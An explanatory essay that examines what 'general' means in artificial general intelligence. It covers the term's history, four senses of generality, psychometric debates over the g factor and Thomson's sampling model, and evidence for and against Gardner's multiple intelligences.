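# Is General Intelligence a Coherent Target for AI?

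## What does "general" mean in artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with human-level or greater ability across a wide range of tasks. People who use the term agree on little beyond that. Several of the largest AI companies are pursuing AGI. George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, or come close, with its new model Astra. Critics reply that "general" doesn't describe anything anyone could build. They argue that human intelligence, the usual yardstick, is either a bundle of separate abilities or a narrow specialisation. Whether they are right depends on what "general" means, and the term has had several meanings from the start.

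### Where the term came from

AI researchers wanted to build general machines before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called for systems that would not depend on a narrow problem domain, as *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recounts. By the 1990s the field was in one of its periodic slumps, and that ambition had become embarrassing. Ben Goertzel, who later popularized the term AGI, told Musser that people took anyone who talked about building real thinking machines for "a nutcase".

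The earliest use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that new technologies would set off an arms race, and he wanted a name for machines that could replace people in industry and battle. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples ranged from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that such machines need not copy the brain or be conscious.

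Gubrud's paper did not popularize the phrase. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this title was too controversial, and he said in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but nobody offered anything better, and the book came out under that title in November 2006. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the name.

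In their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors Pennachin and Goertzel contrast AGI with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used "strong AI" for much the same idea as AGI, but they disliked that term because its opposite, "weak AI", is needlessly insulting to a program like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers had also used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

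It was clearer what AGI was being contrasted with than what "general" meant, and one small circle of colleagues used the word in four senses. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, the single statistical factor that summarises people's scores on different mental tests. The contrast with chess programs suggests instead that "general" refers to how many things a machine can do. When Wang and Goertzel later introduced a volume on the foundations of the field, they asked for a general-purpose capability and also for the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas, which is a matter of learning. Legg, who had supplied the name, went on to write *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with Marcus Hutter. The paper defines machine intelligence over every environment that a computer could simulate.

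### Four senses of "general"

"General" can refer to the g factor, which summarises a pattern in people's test scores. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) stress in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that g describes a population and does not measure how general any one member is. They note that test designers leave out questions that everybody passes or everybody fails, because such questions do not separate one person from another. Abilities that all people share equally and tasks at which all people are hopeless therefore do not affect g. Humans could have a strong g factor whether they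 are good at very many things or at rather few.

In one sense, "general" refers to the **range of tasks** a system can perform now. *On the Measure of a Model* explicitly adopts this sense and distinguishes it from "generalization" as learning theorists use the word. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of generality comes in degrees. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues sort systems into narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this split and propose five levels.

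Breadth also differs from skill. In Musser's example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that savants, people brilliant at a few things, are familiar, and ask whether we can imagine the reverse, an assistant that does a wide range of simple things but nothing hard. The usual definition of AGI requires both breadth and human-level skill, so a system can fall short on either one independently.

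**Learning many tasks.** General intelligence can mean the ability to learn many tasks with time and experience, as distinct from the ability to do many tasks today, however a system acquired those skills. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines it in terms of learning, as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information.

The ability to learn new tasks can exist without the ability to do many already, and vice versa. A newborn child can do almost no adult tasks but will learn a good many of them. A machine with a separate program for each task on a list would pass every one, then fail the first new task added. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat in 1997, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked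 it.

The distinction between doing and learning also affects how a system should be tested. To test what it can do, a tester needs only a wide range of tasks and can ignore where the skills came from. To test how well it learns, the tester must control what the system has met before, give it something new and record how much practice it needs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours learning, because speed of adaptation is a natural measure, whereas a test of doing must cover an ever-growing list of tasks. The advantage is smaller than the paper suggests, because somebody still has to choose the new tasks, and a system may learn one kind quickly and another slowly.

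**Succeeding in every computable environment.** Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Its universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards across all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could in principle simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. Human tasks get no special weight. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one of infinitely many environments. A crude program that only records which action has led to reward after each observation scores higher.

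Legg and Hutter's measure is a scale with no minimum score, so an agent doesn't have to succeed everywhere to count as intelligent. The objection that no machine could solve every possible problem applies only to the top of the scale, and one machine might still score higher than another.

### Four systems under the four senses

The same object can be general in one sense but not in another, and some senses may not apply to it, as the table shows for a calculator, Deep Blue, an adult human and a current language model.

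| | Factor in test scores | Doing many tasks | Learning many tasks | Every computable environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Does not apply to a single device | No | No | Near the bottom of the scale |
| Deep Blue | Does not apply to a single program | No | No | Very low |
| Adult human | Has a standing relative to other people | Yes, for ordinary human tasks | Yes, over a range whose width is in dispute | Far from the top; exact score unknown |
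| Current language model | Applies only to a group of models | Yes, for much that people do with text | In dispute | Far from the top; exact score unknown |

Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports that many researchers answer the critics by pointing out that a person is clearly a generalist compared with a calculator. Goldfeder and colleagues are not persuaded. They write that the claim to generality looks like hubris when an educated adult is asked to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. These examples show a lack of skill at particular tasks more than a lack of breadth, since the adult can learn the moves and pick out a tune. Their argument against treating human learning as evidence of generality is stronger. People can train as doctors, plumbers or mathematicians, but humans devised all these occupations for humans,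 so they cannot show how people would fare with problems of a different kind.

People disagree most about whether language models are general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig had already argued that the language models of the day were general because they could do things their developers had not directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early figure in AGI research, disagrees because of how the models learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first.

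Part of this dispute is about which system people mean. During training, a language model picks up grammar, facts and many skills from text, so the training process learns broadly, though inefficiently. The finished model can use what a user tells it in a conversation, but it does not automatically update its underlying knowledge with new information. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists this gap among the problems still to solve. Whether someone calls the model a general learner may therefore depend on whether they count what it learned during training or only what it learns in use.

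### Three questions about a target

Ambiguity alone does not make a goal incoherent, because a speaker can say which sense they mean. The more serious objection is that the goal is still defective once a sense has been chosen. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that a useful definition must be internally consistent, feasible and open to assessment, and they argue that the popular definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. Their criteria divide the question of whether general intelligence is a coherent target into three: whether the term has one consistent meaning, whether any physical system could satisfy it, and whether anyone could tell when a system had done so.

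The psychologist Howard Gardner claims that people have several relatively independent intelligences, which would leave no single general ability for a machine to match. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, claims that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The Goldfeder paper, which LeCun co-wrote, argues that a definition limited to human tasks, or to any other subset, cannot call itself general. The people who popularised the term did not use it so strictly. Goertzel wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but that some systems can be more general than others. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also offer a bounded meaning, on which a fully general agent handles all tasks up to a given level of difficulty.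 If generality is a matter of degree, a system can be general even though its scope is limited.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the best-known defender of the term on feasibility. He answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general because such an architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Hassabis grants that every finite system must specialise to some degree. They still disagree about whether "general" should describe what an architecture could learn without limits or what a working system can learn within them.

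Even if AGI is taken to mean "human-level" AI, it is hard to tell when a system has reached that level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard. People differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed which tasks to count or how to combine the results. The scale that Legg and Hutter propose avoids comparison with humans, but no computer can calculate it exactly. People close to the technology also disagree widely about the date of AGI's arrival. Agüera y Arcas places it several years in the past, OpenAI suggested September 2026, and Hassabis, according to Tom's Guide, now expects it in 2028 or 2029. They disagree partly about how serious the current models' faults are. But better test scores will not make them agree on a date as long as one of them counts what a model can be asked to do and another requires it to keep learning.

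## Do human mental abilities share a common factor?

Some critics of AGI say that human intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, with no general ability behind them for a machine to match. More than a century of psychological test data shows that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. A general ability would explain this pattern, but several theories that don't assume one also predict it.

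### What Spearman found

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman asked whether cleverness was related to abilities as simple as telling two musical notes apart. He tested children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at a preparatory school for Harrow. The children judged which of two notes was higher and, in some experiments, which of two cards was darker or which of two weights was heavier. Spearman then compared their results with their examination marks or other people's opinions of how bright they were.

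Spearman's best data came from only 22 boys at the preparatory school, all of whom took music lessons. He had their class rankings in Classics, French, English, mathematics and music, adjusted for age, and he had measured the smallest difference in pitch that each boy could hear. He calculated the correlation between every pair of these measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. All fifteen correlations were positive, averaging 0.61. The highest was 0.83, between Classics and French. Oddly, a good ear for pitch correlated more strongly with Classics (0.66) than with music (0.40).

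Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity have in common "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that whatever else a task requires is specific to that task. Some of his calculations went further than his data supported. Measurement error weakens correlations, so he corrected for it when estimating the true correlation between general intelligence and a general power of sensory discrimination. Three of the five corrected values were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. He averaged all five and got almost exactly 1.

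The positive correlations themselves have held up. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, count hundreds of later studies that found the same pattern and call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

### How a factor comes out of a table of correlations

Factor analysis is a statistical method that accounts for the correlations between scores on many tests using a few underlying variables, called factors. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

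| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mental rotation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Digit memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The simplest way to summarise this table is to find its first principal component, the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If each test is scaled to have a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the total variance is 4. The weights are equal because every pair of tests has the same correlation, and by convention their squares add up to 1, so each weight is one half. The variance of the plain sum of the scores is the total of all sixteen numbers in the table, which is 10. Halving every score divides that variance by four, giving 2.5, which is called the component's eigenvalue. Since 2.5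 is 62.5% of 4, a single number per person captures 62.5% of the variation in the four tests. If the tests were uncorrelated, no component could capture more than 25%.

Kovacs and Conway report that g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance when large samples take a varied set of tests. The 62.5% is not quite comparable, because a principal component also includes some variation that belongs to one test alone. Spearman's model separates each score into a part due to g and a part specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their "loadings", which are their correlations with g. In the example every correlation is 0.5, so every loading must be about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The share of a test's variance due to g is the square of its loading, so here g accounts for 50%, the top of the reported range. Correlations of 0.4 would give the bottom. Even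 at the top, half of the variance on a typical test comes from narrower abilities, luck and measurement error.

Finding a g factor adds no evidence beyond the positive manifold. If all the correlations in a table are positive, a general factor that correlates positively with every test is mathematically guaranteed. Researchers still need to explain why the correlations are positive.

### The same table without a general ability

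Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, worked out an explanation that needs no general ability. Imagine that the mind contains 100 small elements, and that a person's strength in one of them tells us nothing about their strength in any other. Each test draws on 50 elements at random, and the score is their sum. Any two tests will then share about 25 elements. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

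r = 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

This reproduces the table above. Because the draws are random, two tests will mostly share between 20 and 30 elements, so the correlations will mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.6. A larger pool of elements would bring them closer to 0.5. A psychologist who analysed the scores would find a strong general factor, although no single ability produces it. About six elements will enter all four tests by chance, but those six alone would produce correlations of only about 0.12. With ten tests, usually no element would enter all of them, and the correlations would still centre on 0.5.

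Thomson developed this random version over several decades. His first demonstration was more contrived, and he meant it to challenge the evidence that Spearman valued most. If a single factor explains a table of correlations, one test's correlations with the remaining tests should all be the same multiple of another's. Spearman's data came fairly close to this pattern. The correlations of Classics with the four remaining measures were between 2% and 16% higher than those of French. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and took it as a sign of a general factor.

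Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, built ten imaginary tests out of 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but none towards more than five. The resulting correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those in a table that did contain a general factor, and he calculated that telling the two tables apart would take a sample of more than a thousand people. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys, and the resulting scores met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones, but he warned readers not to infer that general ability was a fiction.

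Spearman's side still has defenders. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) points out that if two tests draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂), which is equivalent to the product of two g loadings. In his view, an element that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson only divided g into parts. He adds that Thomson's theory doesn't explain how the mind would choose the right elements for a problem and combine their work.

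Tredoux is right that the theory leaves this out. But his claim that Thomson's elements are slices of g depends on how one defines general ability. Two people could have the same total across the 100 elements but be strong in almost entirely different ones. Their total would help predict how they do on a new test, but it would not measure any single property of the brain.

### Causes that could produce the positive manifold

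The most straightforward explanation is a **common cause**, some property of the brain that differs from person to person and affects every mental task. Spearman later thought of it as mental energy. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, proposed the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck proposed how efficiently nerves transmit signals. If there is a common cause, researchers should eventually find something measurable that tracks g closely. According to Kovacs and Conway, one promising candidate is the condition of the brain's white matter, the tissue that connects its regions, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in g.

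**Mutualism** is the idea that abilities become correlated because they help one another develop. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), give the example of short-term memory. A better memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. They borrowed their equations from ecology, where biologists use them for species that benefit from each other's presence. The level xᵢ of each mental process changes over time like this:

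dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The number aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit the process would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly process j helps it. When growth stops, the left side is zero and xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each process ends at its own limit plus the help it receives.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew all the limits independently, with an average of 3, so nobody had a general advantage built in. When the processes didn't help each other, the correlations between them were close to zero. When every Mᵢⱼ was set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well, even though no quantity in the model corresponds to g. The equation implies that the average process then levels off at 12, because the other fifteen help it. If someone has a high limit for memory, part of that advantage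 passes to all their other processes.

Kovacs and Conway's **process overlap theory** descends from Thomson's. Like Thomson, they hold that different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, but they do not treat the processes as interchangeable. Executive processes, such as those that control attention, are used in many kinds of tests, while more specialised processes deal only with words, for example, or only with shapes. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that the executive processes make all tests correlate and the specialised ones make similar tests cluster together. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat an IQ score as an index that summarises specific abilities but does not cause them, just as a price index summarises the prices of many goods without causing them.

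This theory comes closer to describing a general ability than Thomson's did, because in it some processes serve many kinds of task. But there are several such processes, and a person may be good at some and poor at others.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

More tables of correlations will not decide between Spearman and Thomson, because their models can produce the same ones. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests looking at how individual scores are distributed instead. If one factor lies behind four tests, people's expected scores, plotted in four dimensions, must fall along a line, whereas with a hundred elements they can fall anywhere. Real scores contain noise, so they would scatter around the line even if there were only one factor. Shalizi offers the method only as an idea for somebody to try.

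Van der Maas and colleagues say the strongest evidence against mutualism would be a variable that correlated perfectly with g. A strong g factor in infants would also be a problem, because in their model the processes start out unrelated. So would a close link between infants' scores and their intelligence as adults. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at eighteen, and other researchers have replicated this many times. The result fits mutualism but gives it only limited support, because tests for babies have to measure very different things from tests for adults.

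Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. One injury can impair a person's spatial abilities but spare their verbal ones, and a different injury can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if people used the same general ability for both. This is less of a problem for Jensen's version of the common cause, because a property such as speed could affect the whole brain while an injury disabled only part of it. Jensen and Eysenck used the same evidence against Thomson, since damage to widely shared elements ought to harm performance on every test. They also objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks look nearly the same.

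Mutualism is easier to reconcile with such injuries, because processes that helped each other to grow need not depend on each other afterwards. It is hard to refute by experiment, though. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that changing one part of a complex system often has little effect, so mutualism could still be true even if training people's working memory did not improve their other abilities.

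Test scores have also risen unevenly over time. Average gains on tests of reasoning with abstract patterns have been as large as 15 IQ points in a generation, while gains on vocabulary and mental arithmetic were 2 or 3 points in half a century. If a single common cause had improved, all the scores should have risen together. Some defenders of g answer that narrower abilities improved and g did not, but other researchers dispute this.

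Recent work has not settled the matter. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, restate process overlap theory with more emphasis on attention. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, call for models of how thinking works and develops that also explain the differences between people. The explanations may be compatible. Van der Maas and colleagues allowed in 2006 that a full account might need a few especially important processes, mutual help between abilities and overlapping tests together. A single cause strong enough to explain most of g looks unlikely, because a long search has so far found only weak candidates.

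### From one factor to a hierarchy

Spearman's original model had one general factor and a separate specific factor for each test. He already had a sign that this was too simple, because his two Latin measures had something in common that they did not share with his two French ones. Later researchers found many such clusters. For instance, vocabulary scores correlate more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation.

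In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone replaced g with a small set of "primary mental abilities", which he took to be unrelated. These abilities turned out to be correlated, and their correlations yielded a general factor. Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge. He and his student John Horn later added other broad abilities but put no g above them. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top.

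The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines these two schemes. Its list of broad abilities has changed between versions, but it usually includes the following.

| Broad ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Find the rule behind a series of shapes |
| Comprehension and knowledge | Explain what a word means |
| Working memory | Repeat a string of digits backwards |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Learn pairs of words and recall them later |
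| Visual processing | Recognise an object after rotating it in the mind |
| Auditory processing | Pick out speech sounds from noise |
| Processing speed | Match simple symbols against the clock |
| Reaction and decision speed | Press a button as soon as a light comes on |
| Quantitative knowledge | Solve a problem in school mathematics |
| Reading and writing | Understand a passage or spell a word |

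Some versions split long-term memory into learning and retrieval, or add specialised knowledge, touch, smell and control of movement.

Psychologists can explain the correlations among the broad abilities by placing g above them, as Carroll did, or they can record the correlations without adding g. Kovacs and Conway note that a model of the second kind will usually fit the data too. The hierarchy does not favour a common cause either, because processes that help one another can also produce it. Van der Maas and colleagues divided 16 simulated processes into four groups, with strong help within each group and weak help between groups, and obtained four broad factors with a general factor above them. If the links between groups were weak enough, the four factors would become independent, as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences requires.

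### What g cannot settle

g describes how people differ, rather than something inside each person. If John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, the positive manifold implies that he will probably do better than most on mental rotation too, but not that he uses the same ability for both. Kovacs and Conway illustrate the difference with the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities and limitations but would not have g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. Jensen agreed, writing that one could discover a mental process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing several.

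So the positive manifold shows neither that the mind has a single general mechanism that engineers could copy nor that general ability is an illusion. If Thomson was right, people use many parts of the mind to do a wide range of things. A machine could likewise do a wide range of tasks without having a single component responsible for its generality.

A species can also have a strong g factor whether its range of abilities is wide or narrow. If a species could do only the four tasks in the example above, and every pair correlated at 0.5, its general factor would be exactly as strong as that of another species that could do those four tasks and a thousand more equally well. Factor analyses of AI models have the same limitation, because they describe how the models in a sample differ. Finding out whether humans are general compared with other possible minds would require tasks that every human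 fails, which intelligence tests leave out.

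## Does the evidence support Gardner's multiple intelligences?

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have seven separate intelligences, and he later added an eighth. If he is right, there is no single human ability for a machine to match. The evidence counts against eight fully independent intelligences, although parts of the brain specialise. Even if the eight were fully independent, AGI would still be a coherent goal, because a goal can require several abilities at once.

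### What counts as an intelligence

Gardner started from the complaint that IQ tests miss most of the mental abilities that make someone a chess champion, a concert violinist or a great athlete. *Multiple Intelligences in a Nutshell* defines an intelligence as a capacity, rooted in human biology, to process a certain kind of information, which people use to solve problems or make things that their culture values. All human groups have language, for example, but one culture may cultivate it mainly as writing and another as oratory.

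Gardner's original seven intelligences were linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (control of one's own movements), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He tested candidates against eight criteria and accepted those that met all or most of them.

| Criterion | Evidence for a musical intelligence |
|---|---|
| Brain damage can remove it or spare it separately | Some injuries cause amusia, a selective loss of musical ability |
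| Some people are exceptional at it | Yehudi Menuhin was an international performer by the age of ten; some autistic children play beautifully but cannot otherwise communicate |
| It has a core operation | Sensitivity to the relations between pitches |
| It develops along its own path | Infants already show a raw musical ability |
| It has a plausible evolutionary history | Stone Age societies made music, and birdsong is a parallel in other species |
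| People can express it in symbols | Musical notation |
| Psychological experiments support it | Other tones disturb people's memory for a pitch far more than spoken numbers do |
| Scores on mental tests support it | Musical tests had no significant correlation with general ability in a 2006 study |

The first six rows follow Gardner's summary. Diana Deutsch reported the memory experiment in 1970, and three critics of Gardner's theory tested it in the 2006 study. Music does well overall, although Gardner concedes that musical skill has a less definite place in the brain than language.

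Gardner added an eighth intelligence after the biologist Ernst Mayr told him that the first seven could never explain Charles Darwin. He called it naturalist intelligence, the capacity to tell species, clouds, rocks and other natural things apart. He also spent most of a year considering spiritual intelligence but rejected it, partly because feeling at one with the world is an experience and not a way of processing information. He was more receptive to "existential" intelligence, the capacity to ponder life and death, but he knew of no brain regions devoted to it, so he gives the total as "8 ½ Intelligences".

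These criteria leave a lot to Gardner's judgement because he does not specify how much evidence each one needs. Some of the evidence would also fit a theory of general ability. For example, Gardner describes how children's language grows more complex with age. *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, a book chapter republished by the IQ test company RIOT IQ, points out that many theories can accommodate this.

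The number of intelligences also depends on how finely one divides the mind. Some brain injuries destroy the ability to recognise faces but leave most other abilities intact. Yet *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (Gardner and Moran, 2006) treats face detection as only a component of an intelligence. It places the intelligences at a middle level, between such components and the professions and arts in which people use them. This is reasonable, but someone who chose a finer level could count dozens. Gardner has called the intelligences "useful fictions" for discussing abilities that blend into one another.

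### Do the intelligences vary independently?

Few psychologists deny that people have several abilities, and the CHC model includes about ten broad ones. Gardner's distinctive claim is that his intelligences are largely independent, so a person's talent for mathematics does little to predict their talent for music or language. In 1993, he and his colleague Joseph Walters acknowledged that a significant correlation between the intelligences, on appropriate tests, would invalidate their independence (quoted in Waterhouse, 2023, *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*).

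In a 2006 study, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon looked for such correlations. They gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. *Beyond g* reports that most of the domains included nonverbal tests.

| Domain | Did its tests correlate significantly with general ability? |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | Yes |
| Logical-mathematical | Yes |
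| Spatial | Yes |
| Naturalist | Yes |
| Interpersonal | Yes |
| Intrapersonal | One did, the other did not |
| Musical | No |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | No |

The test scores were positively correlated with one another, with a large g factor. A test of mathematical reasoning and a naturalist classification task had the highest loadings on it. Visser and her colleagues concluded that Gardner was wrong about eight independent intelligences. They thought the exceptions to the correlation were tests that depended on more than thinking, such as hearing, coordination or personality.

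The exceptions still deserve some weight. Among Spearman's schoolboys, those with a good ear for pitch tended to get high marks in Classics, but Visser found no significant link between musical tests and general ability in a sample of 200, nine times as large. The studies used different tests, and a correlation below about 0.14 would not be significant at the usual threshold in a sample of 200, so a weak link may exist. The evidence therefore supports Gardner's theory most for music and movement, which its critics would call talents, and least for the abilities that nearly everyone calls intelligence.

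Gardner replied that the tests correlated because they all relied on linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence, whatever else they were meant to measure. Visser and her colleagues answered that a correlation depends on differences between people. If everyone in a sample reads the instructions easily, reading them adds nothing to the differences in scores, so it cannot make two tests correlate. They also asked Gardner to produce tests he would accept.

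Their answer deals with easy instructions better than with hard reasoning, because a wordless puzzle may still favour people who reason well. Suppose that spatial, naturalist and logical-mathematical intelligence are unrelated and vary equally between people. If a spatial test draws equally on spatial and logical-mathematical intelligence, and a naturalist test draws equally on naturalist and logical-mathematical intelligence, the two tests share half of what they measure and their scores will correlate at 0.5. This is a small-scale version of Godfrey Thomson's argument about overlapping elements, and it fits Gardner's view that the intelligences always work together in normal adults.

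The problem with this defence is that an ability that helps with spatial puzzles, classification and most other mental tests is close to what other psychologists mean by general ability. Gardner would just be calling it logical-mathematical intelligence and listing it as one of eight intelligences. The high loading of the mathematical reasoning test is consistent with either description.

Gardner's preferred alternative is "intelligence-fair" assessment, which means observing each intelligence in its natural setting. Interpersonal intelligence, for instance, would be observed during social activities, and bodily intelligence during movement. In the 1980s he and his colleagues developed such activities for young children in Project Spectrum and found distinctive profiles in children as young as three or four. Uneven profiles do not show that the intelligences are independent, though, since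 most people would have some strengths and weaknesses even if every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5. Gardner then decided not to develop further tests, partly because he feared that schools would label children as "music smart" or socially stupid.

Other researchers have tried tasks closer to the ones Gardner wants. Castejón, Pérez and Gilar (2010) analysed activities from Project Spectrum. The best-fitting model, though imperfect, treated the intelligences as correlated but partly distinct, according to Waterhouse. Almeida and colleagues (2010) gave 294 children tasks for six of the intelligences as well as a conventional set of aptitude tests. They found one factor for Gardner's tasks, another for the conventional tests and no general factor across both.

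Waterhouse takes the single factor among Gardner's tasks as evidence that the intelligences are not independent. But the same study gives some support to Gardner's complaint that conventional tests miss something, unless the children were responding to the difference between two styles of testing. Waterhouse also cites a factor analysis that did find separate linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial abilities. The studies' samples and methods vary too much for a precise verdict, but on balance the intelligences overlap and are partly distinct.

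By 2006 Gardner was less willing to judge the theory by correlations between intelligences. Gardner and Moran suggest that such correlations might reflect "searchlight" profiles, in which a person moves easily among intelligences of similar strength. If the theory fits both correlated and uncorrelated intelligences, neither pattern of scores can be evidence against it, and the test that Gardner and Walters accepted in 1993 no longer applies.

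### Are there separate systems in the brain?

Lynn Waterhouse, a psychologist at the College of New Jersey, has criticised the theory since at least 2006, at first for lacking empirical support. Gardner and Moran replied that it rests on hundreds of studies from several disciplines. They compared it to evolution and plate tectonics, theories that no single experiment could settle and that become more or less plausible as evidence accumulates. Researchers can legitimately form a theory by bringing existing findings together, but to support it they need observations that could have contradicted it.

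In 2023 Waterhouse argued that the theory had become a neuromyth, a popular but unscientific belief about how the brain works. Gardner had already rejected that label, saying he never claimed to have a neurological theory. But Waterhouse quotes earlier passages by Gardner that are hard to reconcile with this, including his statement that each intelligence involves processes "carried out by dedicated neural networks". Rousseau (2021), in *“Neuromyths” and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory*, considers the theory legitimate and thinks brain research could confirm it. He thinks the myth is the belief that pupils learn more when lessons match their strongest intelligence. That belief is widespread. In one survey Waterhouse cites, 90% of trainee teachers in the United States planned to use methods based on the theory.

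When Gardner published *Frames of Mind* in 1983, many scientists thought of the mind as a set of modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the best-known version of this view the same year in *The Modularity of Mind*. A Fodor module is innate, deals with one kind of information and has no access to most of what the person knows. In a familiar optical illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows that they match. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular, but that reasoning and forming beliefs were not, because they can draw on anything a person knows. His theory gives Gardner limited support, since most of what Gardner calls intelligence involves reasoning and forming beliefs.

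**Evidence from brain damage** was a large part of Gardner's original case, as he acknowledges in *Multiple Intelligences*. Damage to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, can leave a person able to understand sentences but unable to build any except the simplest. People with Alzheimer's disease may lose much of their spatial, logical and linguistic ability but remain polite and well groomed, while people with Pick's disease, which damages regions nearer the front of the brain, lose their social graces early. These cases show that the abilities depend on at least partly different tissue, though much of the tissue may still be shared. Brain damage can also impair much narrower abilities separately. Some patients can name tools but not living things, and a few can name living things but not tools. If every ability that can be lost separately counted as an intelligence, people would have far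 more than Gardner's eight.

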